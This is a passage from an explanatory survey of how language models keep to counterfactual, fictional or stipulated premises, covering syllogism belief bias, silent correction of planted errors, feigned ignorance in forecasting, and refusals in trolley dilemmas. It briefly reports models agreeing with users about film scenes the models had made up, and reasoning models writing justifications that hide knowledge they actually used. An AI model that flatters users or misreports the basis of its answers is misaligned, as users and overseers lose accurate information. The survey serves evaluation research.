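Everything in it is true, but the argument is invalid. The premises leave open whether roses are flowers or something else that needs water. Keeping the form and changing the words makes the mistake obvious:

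> All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects.

A model that accepts the argument about roses but rejects the one about mice is judging the arguments by whether their conclusions are true. This is a form of override. So is the opposite mistake of rejecting a valid argument because its conclusion is false, such as "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk".

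Poddar and colleagues gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models and compared their accuracy when logic and belief agreed and when they clashed. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored 82.0% when they agreed and 35.2% when they clashed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% and 98.6%. Twelve of the 14 models did better when logic and belief agreed, and the average gap was about 11 points.

The largest gaps may have little to do with belief, though. Half of the syllogisms use nonsense words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues count these with the syllogisms that have unbelievable conclusions. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms in the "agree" group are invalid, against only 20 of the 78 in the "clash" group. A program that always answered "incorrect" would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second. It would have no beliefs, yet its gap of 52 points would be larger than Llama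 3.2 3B's gap of 47. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is more reliable, because a program that always gave the same answer could not score so well on both groups.

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, on five existing datasets and their own set of 1,800 arguments, balanced for validity and belief. Newer models have since replaced all 11. Average accuracy was 72% when the content agreed with the models' knowledge and 58% when it conflicted, even though the models were prompted to reason only from the premises. Longer chains of reasoning did not widen the gap much, but negation did. The gap was about 32 points for arguments of the form "A or B; not A; therefore B".

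### Attempts to reduce the bias

Joishy and colleagues then asked the model whether a statement was factually believable before giving it the logic problem. This halved the gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. When they put both requests into a single prompt, the benefit disappeared. They suggest that answering the factual question separately helps the model keep its knowledge apart from the rules of the task. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the earlier answer makes it clear the next question must be about something other than truth.

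Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared several remedies on six open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They used a measure that penalises a model for depending on belief:

belief bias = |accuracy when logic and belief agree − accuracy when they clash|

penalised accuracy = overall accuracy × (1 − belief bias)

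A model that scores 90% when logic and belief agree and 60% when they conflict, on equal numbers of questions, has an overall accuracy of 75%, a belief bias of 0.30 and a penalised accuracy of 52.5%.

On English syllogisms, the models averaged 58.1% with no help, 72.0% with step-by-step reasoning, and 95.9% after finetuning. The researchers' method reached 97.0% without changing the models' weights. They recorded each model's internal activity on arguments with letters in place of words ("All X need Y") and trained small extra networks to predict that activity from the worded version. They then blended the prediction into the model's activity as it read an argument.

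Maraia and colleagues conclude that this separates logical form from content. The score is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the training matched each worded argument with abstract ones of the same validity. The extra networks could therefore have learned to signal "valid" or "invalid" for the 24 argument forms in the dataset. The method also helped much less in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, where the average rose from 52.0% to 68.4%.

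Another approach does not rely on the language model to judge validity. SemEval, a series of shared tasks in language technology, included a 2026 task on separating content from formal reasoning. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes one entry, the dataset had 960 syllogisms, balanced for validity and believability. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on the main English task. Their system used pattern matching and a language model to extract each argument's form, then looked it up in a table of the 24 traditionally valid forms. This works very well for getting correct verdicts, but it is little evidence of whether a language model can reason from a supposition.

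*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes another entry, reports that content strongly influenced Qwen 3 4B, a small model, when it was used on its own. It also warns that the official ranking could heavily penalise an accurate system with very little bias because there were so few test items.

Large models now make few mistakes when judging syllogisms. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 255 of 256 syllogisms written in ordinary words, although it gave a wrong explanation for 16 of those verdicts. The test didn't compare believable and unbelievable conclusions, but a model that makes one mistake in 256 can't have much belief bias on problems this short.

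### What else changes if Paris moves to Italy?

Every score so far depends on an answer key, and a key for a counterfactual question has to assume that some things stay as they are. In mathematics there is a procedure for this. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, in *Counterfactual reasoning: an analysis of in-context emergence*, use the three steps of the computer scientist Judea Pearl: infer the background conditions from what actually happened, change one thing, and predict the result with the same background. Suppose that

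y = 2x + u

where u stands for everything else that affects y. If x was 3 and y was 7, then u was 1. Had x been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. Small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch learned to solve problems of this type, even though they had to work out the multiplier from examples. The equation fixes what to keep, so there is only one right answer.

No equation exists for Paris. The premise doesn't even settle whether the border has moved or the city has.

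| Question | Italy expands to include Paris | Paris stands on what is now Italian soil |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy | Italy |
| Which river runs through Paris? | The Seine | Probably another river |
| Which country is Lyon in? | Probably Italy | France |
| What is the capital of France? | Unclear | Unclear |

The Eiffel Tower question is good because both readings give the same answer. On the others, a model would lose points for choosing a different reading from the tester's.

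*IfQA* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 3,800 "if" questions collected from crowdworkers. One is what the time difference between Los Angeles and Paris would be if Los Angeles were on the east coast. The question is fair even though it doesn't say whether the time zones stay where they are. Most people would assume they do and answer six hours instead of nine.

Other cases depend more on unstated assumptions. *Counterfactual Analysis by Algorithmic Complexity* (2022) repeats Goodman's example of a match that would have lit if someone had struck it, but not if they had struck it in a room without oxygen. The extra condition reverses the answer, so the first statement must rely on the assumption that oxygen was present.

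Yamin and colleagues' question about cacti has a more serious problem, because a model could accept its premise and still be marked wrong. The intended reasoning is that excessive rain expands deserts and cacti grow in deserts, so excessive rain promotes cactus growth. But the premise changes only what rain does to deserts, and too much water rots a cactus's roots. A model that accepts the premise and also considers the roots could answer "no", which a tester would probably record as override. The prompt without step-by-step instructions also told the model to "extrapolate beyond the given context", which gives it some licence to consider the roots. If many of the contradicting questions are like this one, the near-chance accuracy of GPT-4o and GPT-5 partly measures disagreement with the answer key.

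Automatic grading makes such disagreements hard to see. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026), a paper on changing the facts stored in a model, includes instructions for its automatic grader to treat the reference answers as authoritative, judge only the final answer, and fail any response that rejects the reference answer for another. This stops the grader from marking a counterfactual answer wrong because it is false in reality. But on the cactus question, the same rules would fail the answer about roots regardless of its reasoning. They would also fail a model that explained both readings of "Paris in Italy" and declined to choose.

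Even for syllogisms, the answer key can be disputed. An example is "All unicorns are horses; all unicorns have a horn; therefore some horses have a horn." This form is valid in traditional logic, which assumes that there are unicorns, but invalid in modern logic, which doesn't. Nine of the 24 traditional forms need an assumption of this kind, so a model that applies modern logic correctly will lose marks on them if the key follows traditional logic.

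### Scoring without a single right answer

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an answer key. It asks the model a question, asks it again under a counterfactual change, and then asks it a third time with the change undone. The model passes if its first and third answers agree, so nobody has to decide the right answer to the counterfactual question. That can be hard to do, as in one of the paper's examples, "Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is 6 divisible by 2?" Answering "no" contradicts the fact that 2 × 3 = 6, and answering "yes" contradicts the meaning of "prime".

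A model can pass by ignoring the change and answering "yes" all three times, because its answers are then consistent. In the standard version, the model also writes all three answers in one response, so it can copy the first into the third. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the copying problem and suggest separate prompts when it matters. The method is closer to a test for leakage than for override, and it needs an independent check that the model adopted the premise in between.

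Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, grade the explanation instead. Their 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted, have no single right answer. A grading model, GPT-5.4, divides each response into causal steps and checks whether the text supports each one. It also scores the response against a list of requirements for that question, including keeping to the premise. The final score, the average of the two, agreed fairly well with human ratings (a correlation of 0.83, against 0.94 between humans).

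### Newer models

GPT-5.5 scored highest on Wang and colleagues' questions, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. These scores aren't percentages of correct answers, and a sound but terse response can lose points for leaving out steps. The grader found departures from the premise ("premise drift") in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak responses (those scoring below 60), 30.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's, and between 35% and 39% of the other four models'. Unsupported or missing causal steps were more common than premise drift for every model. Current models thus seem to have more trouble working out distant consequences than keeping to the premise, at least when the question makes the premise this obvious.

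A small experiment with altered laws of physics supports the same conclusion. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three invented or outdated systems of physics. In the simplest, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv), so an object stops as soon as nothing pushes it. The main finding was a gap between how well the models predicted the direction of a change and how well they calculated its size. Calculation was the bottleneck in the hardest world, where the new laws affected four areas of physics at once. The experiment had only 45 trials in total, so it is more a description of a few cases than a measurement.

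Override still occurs in newer models. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) asked the same questions about original databases and versions with altered facts. On questions that required longer chains of reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 94.6% correctly from the originals and 89.2% from the altered versions. Many of the changed answers came with justifications from real-world knowledge. On the easiest questions, the same model did slightly better with the altered data. This suggests that harder reasoning makes override more likely, whereas Joishy and colleagues found that extra steps made little difference. The tasks may explain the disagreement, because a model has more chances to substitute a familiar fact when it follows a path through tables than when it follows a longer chain of "if" statements.

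A larger model isn't always better at this. Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, tested models on policy questions, some with counter-intuitive answers. On those, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73.5% and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.8%. GPT-4.1, an older model, scored 43.2% on the harder version of the test, where guessing would give 33%. But across all the models, accuracy on the harder version was about the same for obvious cases (68.2%) as for counter-intuitive ones (69%), so intuition alone doesn't explain the errors.

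High scores can also mislead. Recent reasoning models regularly score above 90% on CLadder, a widely used program that generates yes/no questions about cause and effect, including counterfactual ones. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that a simple statistical classifier could reach 87% using superficial features of the wording and numbers. Many questions can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities given. When the researchers deleted the background conditions and causal structure needed for a proper solution, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

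Models that did well on CLadder, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored no better than chance on CounterBench, a similar test. Clarke and colleagues think the models had probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data. That is a good explanation for the high scores, but it is less clear why such capable models scored so poorly on CounterBench. Before treating that result as a failure of reasoning, a tester should check whether people agree with CounterBench's answer key.

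## Testing whether a model keeps to a text that contradicts what it knows

People often ask models to summarise, rewrite or continue a text that contains false statements. The text is then the frame, and a model that replaces its false statements with true ones commits override. But users sometimes want errors corrected, so a tester has to decide beforehand which corrections count as mistakes.

Suppose a student writes in an essay that Confucius was a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and a teacher asks a model to summarise the essay. The model can handle the error in three ways.

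| Behaviour | Summary | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Silent correction | Confucius was a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. | Polishing the user's own draft, if the user has asked for errors to be fixed |
| Open correction | The essay calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period, but he was Chinese and lived over 2,000 years earlier. | Marking a student's work |
| Faithful reproduction | Confucius was a US philosopher of the Civil War period. | Transcripts, legal evidence, fiction |

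Silent correction is the worst choice for the teacher because it hides the mistake. But the instruction "Summarise this text" does not rule it out, and a careful human assistant might also fix an obvious slip. A clearer instruction would be "Keep every statement as the text has it, even if it is false, and list any errors separately at the end."

### How often models correct a text silently

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, planted errors in 1,000 Wikipedia texts by replacing names of people, places and other things. They did this in two ways. For "hard" swaps, GPT-4o chose a different name of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. For "soft" swaps, they represented the name as a vector (a list of numbers that captures roughly how a word is used) and added random noise:

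new vector = original vector + α × noise

They then took the vocabulary word whose vector was closest to the result. A larger α moves the new word further from the original. They mostly set α to 0.1, which in their example replaces Einstein with Bohr.

Eight models summarised and rephrased the altered texts, and a program searched each output for the original name and the planted one. An output with only the original name counted as a silent correction, and one with only the planted name counted as faithful. Outputs with both names, which include open corrections, went into a separate category, as did outputs with neither.

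The table shows how often six of the models silently corrected soft swaps. The "if mentioned" columns, calculated from the published figures, leave out cases where neither name appeared.

| Model | Summaries | Summaries, if mentioned | Rephrasing | Rephrasing, if mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 41% | 5.0% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 33% | 5.4% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32% | 10.5% | 20% |
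| o1 | 3.9% | 25% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 20% | 5.4% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 6% | 1.2% | 3% |

The rates for summaries look low mainly because a summary leaves out most names. When GPT-4o did mention a name that the researchers had changed, it silently restored the original about a third of the time. Omission also makes a swap's position in the text seem to matter more than it does. GPT-4o corrected 11.8% of the soft swaps in the first quarter of a text and 1.0% of those in the last quarter, but among the names it mentioned, the rates were 41% and 21%.

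Larger models generally made more silent corrections, which makes sense because a model can't restore a fact it hasn't learned. Hard swaps led to fewer than soft swaps, at most 3.5% in summaries. One possible reason is that the soft method always substitutes a single word, even for a longer name, so some of its swaps may have looked like garbled text.

Stored knowledge may not explain every correction. For hard swaps in the first quarter of a text, GPT-4o's correction rate fell from 4.4% to 1.7% when Li, Zhang and colleagues left out names that occurred more than once. This might be because repeated names are often more important to the text, but if any later mention kept the true name, the model could also have copied it from there. A tester should replace every mention and check that nothing else in the text reveals the original name.

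Questions bring out the conflict more often, because the model can't leave the name out. When GPT-4.1 read an altered text and had to choose between the planted and original names, it chose the planted one for 64% of hard swaps and 40% of soft ones, despite instructions to answer from the text. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, chose the planted name for 83% and 66%. However, GPT-4.1 wrote the questions from the unaltered texts, so their wording may sometimes have pointed to the original name.

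Telling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the given text, and not their own knowledge, roughly halved silent corrections of soft swaps in their summaries. That instruction works for a transcript, but it is less suitable for the student's essay because it also discourages the model from pointing out the error.

### Staying loyal to a story

In fiction, false statements are usually deliberate, so there is less doubt about what the model should do. *L-Eval* (An, Gong and colleagues, 2023) includes 64 true-or-false questions about seven science-fiction texts. For example, the model had to judge the statement "We cannot get to the centre of the Earth" both for the world of the story, where it was false, and for the real world, where it was true. An and colleagues averaged accuracy on the story questions, which they called loyalty, with accuracy on the real-world questions, which they called factuality.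 They added the real-world questions because open models were getting high loyalty scores by making things up. Invented answers often matched the right answers about the stories because most of those contradict reality.

GPT-4 scored 75.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 64.8%. As with relevant and irrelevant premises, the average doesn't show which mistake a model makes. A model that always follows the story and one that always ignores it could both score 50%. Testers should report loyalty and factuality separately. As a control, they should also ask the real-world questions without the story.

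Writing a story gives a model more freedom. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, asked four models from 2023 for short stories in which a given statement was true. When the statement was a piece of fantasy, such as the existence of unicorns, every story began in a world where it was false and then had someone discover otherwise. These stories do what the prompt asked, so they aren't clear cases of a model's knowledge overriding the text, but the models still started from the real world.

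Models also know many stories from training, and a user may misremember one. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to such errors, using a method called HAUNT on 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. A model first wrote two true and two false statements about each work. It then judged the same statements without seeing its earlier labels. Finally, a user told it that the scenes in the two false statements were their favourites.

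For comparison, the researchers also asked about a scene with a reference to Hitler in each film, and repeated the request more explicitly if necessary. They estimate that only 11.6% of the films contain such a reference.

| Model | Accuracy on its own statements about films | Accepted its own false scenes | Confirmed a Hitler reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | Very few | 9.2% |
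| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 11.2% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 13.3% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 58.7% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 64.6% | 77.3% |

Gemini and DeepSeek could usually recognise a false scene when asked to judge it, but more often than not they went along with a user who liked it. DeepSeek praised a scene from *The Shawshank Redemption* that it had made up. Here the model abandons the facts of the film to agree with the user, which is neither override nor leakage. In July, Dutta, Dutta and colleagues (2026) published a version with six open models, which did much worse than the best commercial ones.

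GPT-5 rejected most of its own false scenes but accepted most of the Hitler references. A model can reject a scene in which the hero of *The Shawshank Redemption* is recaptured if it knows that he gets away, but it would have to know the whole script to reject a passing reference to Hitler. The Hitler question therefore partly measures gaps in the model's knowledge of the script. The main test also has a weakness. Most of its statements were never checked against the films, so a model that changes its answer may occasionally be right to do so.

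### Pretending not to know

Some frames require a model to ignore things it knows. To test a model's forecasting, for instance, researchers may ask about past events and tell it to use only what people knew at the time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the outcomes, while others happened afterwards.

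They scored each forecast with the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. If the models had set aside what they knew, they should have scored about the same on both sets of questions. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the sets. It worked much better for business questions (91%) than for politics (33%), perhaps because the training data covered major political events heavily.

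The gap doesn't seem to come from harder questions, since human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. On questions about the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On events that neither model could have known about, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know about events up to a few months after its stated cutoff. That would make the measured gap too small, so it can't be what caused the gap.

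Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to detect this kind of override. When the three models trained for reasoning wrote out their steps, 98.8% of the texts did not mention later events. Yet these models had a larger gap than the other six (0.097 against 0.067). Li, Wang and colleagues think such training teaches models to write acceptable justifications for answers they already know. Another possible explanation is that the reasoning models remember more outcomes.

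Better prompts help somewhat. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports mixed results from telling models to ignore later knowledge. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), prompts that made the model recall relevant knowledge before answering worked better than asking for a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning. The recall prompts helped most when the knowledge to be ignored was only causally related to the question.

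Playing a historical character raises the same problem. *TimeChara* (2024) tested whether characters show knowledge of events from later in their own stories. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested models playing 40 real and fictional characters with two types of question. A model playing Shakespeare might be asked whether he knows what a smartphone is, and then what he does when his smartphone battery dies. The right answers are "No" and "I cannot answer that question". In 65.0% of cases, GPT-4o denied knowing about the modern thing but still answered the practical question. GPT-5.5 did this in 4.5% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 6.8%.

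GPT-5.5 did far worse with people from outside the character's world. It would respond that Shakespeare didn't know Beth Harmon, the heroine of *The Queen's Gambit*, and then answer a question about who taught her chess. This happened in 87.8% of cases, compared with 78.0% for GPT-4o. The question about the battery addresses Shakespeare directly, but the one about Harmon reads like ordinary trivia, so a model might reasonably treat it as no longer meant for the character. A tester can avoid this by addressing every question to Shakespeare.

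The two models also failed differently. GPT-5.5 gave the true answer, which is override, in 519 of its about 640 failures, while GPT-4o did so in only 60 of about 570. In the rest of its failures, GPT-4o chose a wrong answer, breaking the rules of the role without using the fact it was supposed to ignore.

Models can also make it too obvious that they are keeping to a period. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that when models were asked for text as if from 1914, up to 20% of the outputs contained disclaimers such as "I am not familiar with *x* as of 1914". Human readers could still detect differences after finetuning. The alternative is to train a model only on old texts, so that it has no later knowledge to suppress. The researchers did this with books from 1880 to 1914, but their model was small and much less fluent.

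### Mistaking true news for fiction

Models sometimes make the reverse mistake and treat a true report as fiction because it describes events after their training. In April 2025 a user complained in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* that the model had called dates in 2025 "far in the future" and attributed them to the computer's clock. That November, Gemini 3 denied that it was 2025 when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested it, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, another user reports that the model treated a factual text as fiction, partly because the text mentioned GPT-5.

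A likely explanation is that people wrote most of the training data before late 2025, so texts set in that period were usually predictions or stories.

This mistake doesn't always show in the answer. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes a February 2026 test in which Gemini 3 Pro was asked who led the US Department of War. In its visible reasoning, the model took the search results to be "alternate reality or satire", but it still correctly named Pete Hegseth. On another question it concluded that it was probably being tested, but there was little wrong with its final answers.

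ChatGPT made a more obvious mistake in January 2026. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen". ChatGPT blamed the supposed confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, which adds that Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* notes that *Wired* used the free default versions, so paid versions may have behaved differently.

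These individual cases don't show how often the mistake happens. To measure the rate, a tester could give a model true reports from after its training and equally surprising invented ones. Without web search, the model can't tell them apart, so it should summarise both faithfully and mark them as unconfirmed. With search, it should confirm the true ones and reject the invented ones. The invented reports are necessary because a model that accepts every report as true would otherwise get a perfect score.

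## Testing whether a model accepts the terms of a moral dilemma

In the best-known moral dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Philosophers use the case to ask whether it is right to cause one death to prevent five. To isolate that question, they stipulate that the lever will work and that nothing else can save the five. Someone who answers "I'd shout to them to get off the track" rejects the second stipulation. People call this "fighting the hypothetical."

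The stipulations of a moral dilemma are premises. A model that replaces them with what it knows about real railways resembles one that overrides the premise of a factual question. Testers can't detect this with an answer key, because people disagree about the right verdict. They have to check whether the model answered the case as stated, whatever its verdict.

These invented replies show five ways a model can respond. In the last row, the tester has changed the case so that the five people are already dead.

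| Response | Example | Answers the case as stated? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | "I can't decide who should live or die." | No |
| Adding an option | "I'd shout a warning to the five people." | No |
| Doubting a stipulated certainty | "The lever would probably jam, so I'd leave it alone." | No |
| Answering with caveats | "I'd pull it, though many people think it's wrong to cause a death." | Yes |
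| Answering the famous version | "I'd pull it, because one death is better than five." | No |

Caveats are a problem only when they replace the answer. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) lists 31 replies to trolley cases from a small open model. Some make a clear choice, such as "I would order the soldier to pull the lever". Another makes no choice and ends by saying that the right thing to do "depends on one's moral values and principles". The model gave that reply a confidence of 8, the same as for some of its clear choices.

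### How wording changes the number of refusals

In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which was not trained this way. A utilitarian judges an action by the total good and harm it does. In the trolley problem, the utilitarian choice is to pull the lever and, in a variant called the footbridge case, to push a person off a bridge to stop the trolley.

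*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. The original prompt was "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", and it also asked for a yes or no and the number of people who would die. GPT-4o said yes 14% of the time. When Himmelreich asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" instead, it said yes 99% of the time.

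Himmelreich's explanation is that "Should I" sounds like a request for advice and sets off safety refusals, which hide a utilitarian tendency. This explanation is incomplete, because GPT-4o said yes every time in another version that described the case in full instead of just naming it and, by Himmelreich's account, still asked "Should I". Perhaps the problem was combining a request for advice with a prompt that stated none of the case's terms. The two questions also differ in meaning, since an action can be permissible without being what one should do.

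The reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, nearly always answered the lever question. They refused mainly on the footbridge case, where o3-mini refused 86% of the time and o3 55% under the original wording. When the case was described in full, o3-mini never refused and answered yes 71% of the time, while o3 still refused 30% of the time and answered yes 43%. When asked whether pushing was permissible, o3-mini answered yes 53% of the time and o3 9%.

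A tester who leaves out the non-answers gets quite different figures from the same replies:

| Model and case, original wording | Yes | No | Refused or unclear | Yes, leaving out non-answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, lever | 14% | 17% | 69% | 45% |
| o3-mini, footbridge | 2% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| o3, footbridge | 5% | 40% | 55% | 11% |

Leaving out the non-answers assumes that they would have split the same way as the rest. For GPT-4o that is clearly wrong, given its 99% under the other wording. But hidden refusals don't account for the whole change. If every non-answer had become a yes, the total would have been 83%, so most of the noes must have changed as well.

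On 5 March 2026, the same version of GPT-4o had answered yes to the original prompt 30% of the time, about twice as often as nine days later. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filtering but couldn't confirm it.

### Counting, dropping and forcing

*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) counts refusals separately. Seven of its eight models would pull the lever and one declined to choose, so the result would have looked unanimous if the refusal had been left out. On the footbridge case, six opposed pushing, Gemini favoured it and one declined. All eight gave a verdict on the classic case of Heinz, a man who steals a drug, but only "when pressed to decide". Pressing evidently removes some refusals, so a tester should record the model's reply both before and after pressing.

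In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 trolley scenarios, some of them absurd, and told each model to answer "without evasion". They also switched off safety filters where they could. In some runs they told the model to follow a moral outlook. The share of yes answers ranged from 31% under family loyalty to 82% under utilitarianism, compared with 66% when no outlook was specified.

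Those figures can't measure how willing the models were to accept the terms, because the prompt left them no way to object. Some scenarios gave them good reason to object. One, as listed in the paper, has only a trolley heading towards five sentient robots and the question "What do you do?" If the models saw that wording, a yes or no meant very little. Ding and colleagues also treat a high share of yes answers as assertiveness, so a firm "no" counts as hesitation. In 8% of the replies with no outlook specified, the explanation contradicted the answer. Some of these may be objections that the format forced into a yes or no.

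Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, used 640 cases about whom a self-driving car should save. If a model refused or used the wrong format, they asked again, up to ten times in all. Retrying can hide a strong tendency to refuse. A model that refuses four times out of five, independently each time, will still produce at least one answer in ten attempts with a probability of

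1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

and would appear to have a view on 89% of the cases. The distortion was probably smaller in this study, because most models needed fewer than two attempts on average and bad formatting was a more common problem than refusal. Publishing the number of refusals before the first answer would settle it.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an earlier study of self-driving car dilemmas. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, chose one of the two cases in about 80% of its 50,000 replies. The rest included refusals such as "I cannot choose between the two cases". Oh and Demberg considered these good responses in principle, but excluded them because the statistical method needs a choice.

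They also tried to prevent refusals by telling the models never to start a reply with "I". With that instruction, and with the options labelled (A) and (B) instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", Llama 2 stopped refusing in the usual words, but all its valid answers were (B), so they no longer depended on who would die.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

A model that accepts the terms of a dilemma should give the same verdict when only the presentation changes. Oh and Demberg tested this with 16 combinations of wording, order and labels. Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent model. When the labels were kept as "Case 1" and "Case 2", changing the wording or order altered 16% of its choices on average, but only 13% of its choices stayed the same across all 16 versions. For Llama 3 8B, only 1% stayed the same across all 16.

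Comparing only two wordings would make a model look more stable than it is. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five leading models with and without extended reasoning, and includes ten scenarios in two equivalent wordings each. Two wordings can reveal large effects, but they can't show whether a verdict would stay the same under a third or fourth.

Newer models' moral verdicts still depend on how the points for and against an action are presented. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asked for moral advice and raised one point for and one point against an action. They tested four models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Swapping the order of the two points changed the verdict in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model.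 Spreading the points over several messages instead of one changed it in 10% to 24%. Irrelevant remarks, such as talk about the weather, did not have this effect.

The models replied in their own words, so the format did not force them to choose. This is closer to ordinary use than a yes/no question. However, a tester has to decide whether moving from "yes" to "it depends" counts as a changed verdict, and should report such moves separately from changes to "no".

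### Extra options and private probabilities

People also look for a way out of dilemmas. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, describe two earlier experiments. In 2022 Guzmán and colleagues gave 1,745 people a dilemma about a war, with intermediate options that partly satisfied both conflicting values. Of these people, 71% chose a compromise at least once. In 2013 Di Nucci added a third option to the standard trolley case by letting the bystander sacrifice himself. People were then much less willing to divert the trolley onto someone else.

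These people weren't fighting the hypothetical, because the experimenters had offered them the extra options. But Di Nucci's result shows why it matters whether people accept that there are only two options. Someone who privately thinks of a third may judge pulling the lever differently from someone who doesn't, and researchers can't tell from a yes/no answer whether a person thought of one.

Choi and colleagues compared people with 15 models on 307 dilemmas, half of them based on film plots and half on decisions an AI system might face. Besides its two original options, each dilemma had a compromise and a "reframed" option that changed the nature of the conflict. The people and models had to choose one of the four, so random choices would fall on the compromise or the reframed option half the time.

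| Who wrote the added options | People choosing one | Models choosing one |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 82% |

Models don't seem to have a general preference for a third option, since they chose the human-written alternatives less often than chance. The two rows cover different dilemmas, so something other than who wrote the options may have caused the difference. The results also may not apply to the trolley case, because the added options were unpopular in the film dilemmas about safety and security, which resemble it most.

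Doubting a stipulated certainty is harder to notice than adding an option, because it can produce an ordinary yes or no. Suppose that someone considering the footbridge case believes that the push will stop the trolley with probability p. Pushing costs one life for certain and saves five with probability p, so on average

net lives saved = 5p − 1

Pushing saves lives on average only if p, the probability that the body stops the trolley, is above 0.2. Someone who cares only about the number of lives should push if they accept the stipulated p = 1, but not if they privately put p at 0.1, because pushing would then lose half a life on average. The tester would record two people who differed only in this estimate as a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian.

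It is easier to believe that pulling a lever will divert a trolley than that pushing someone in front of it will stop it. Some of the difference between answers to the two cases could therefore come from doubts that the push would work, rather than from moral objections to pushing someone. A tester can check by asking people and models, after they give their verdict, how likely they thought the push was to work. If those who say "no" to pushing give much lower estimates than those who say "yes", the verdicts are poor evidence about their values.

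### Answering the famous version

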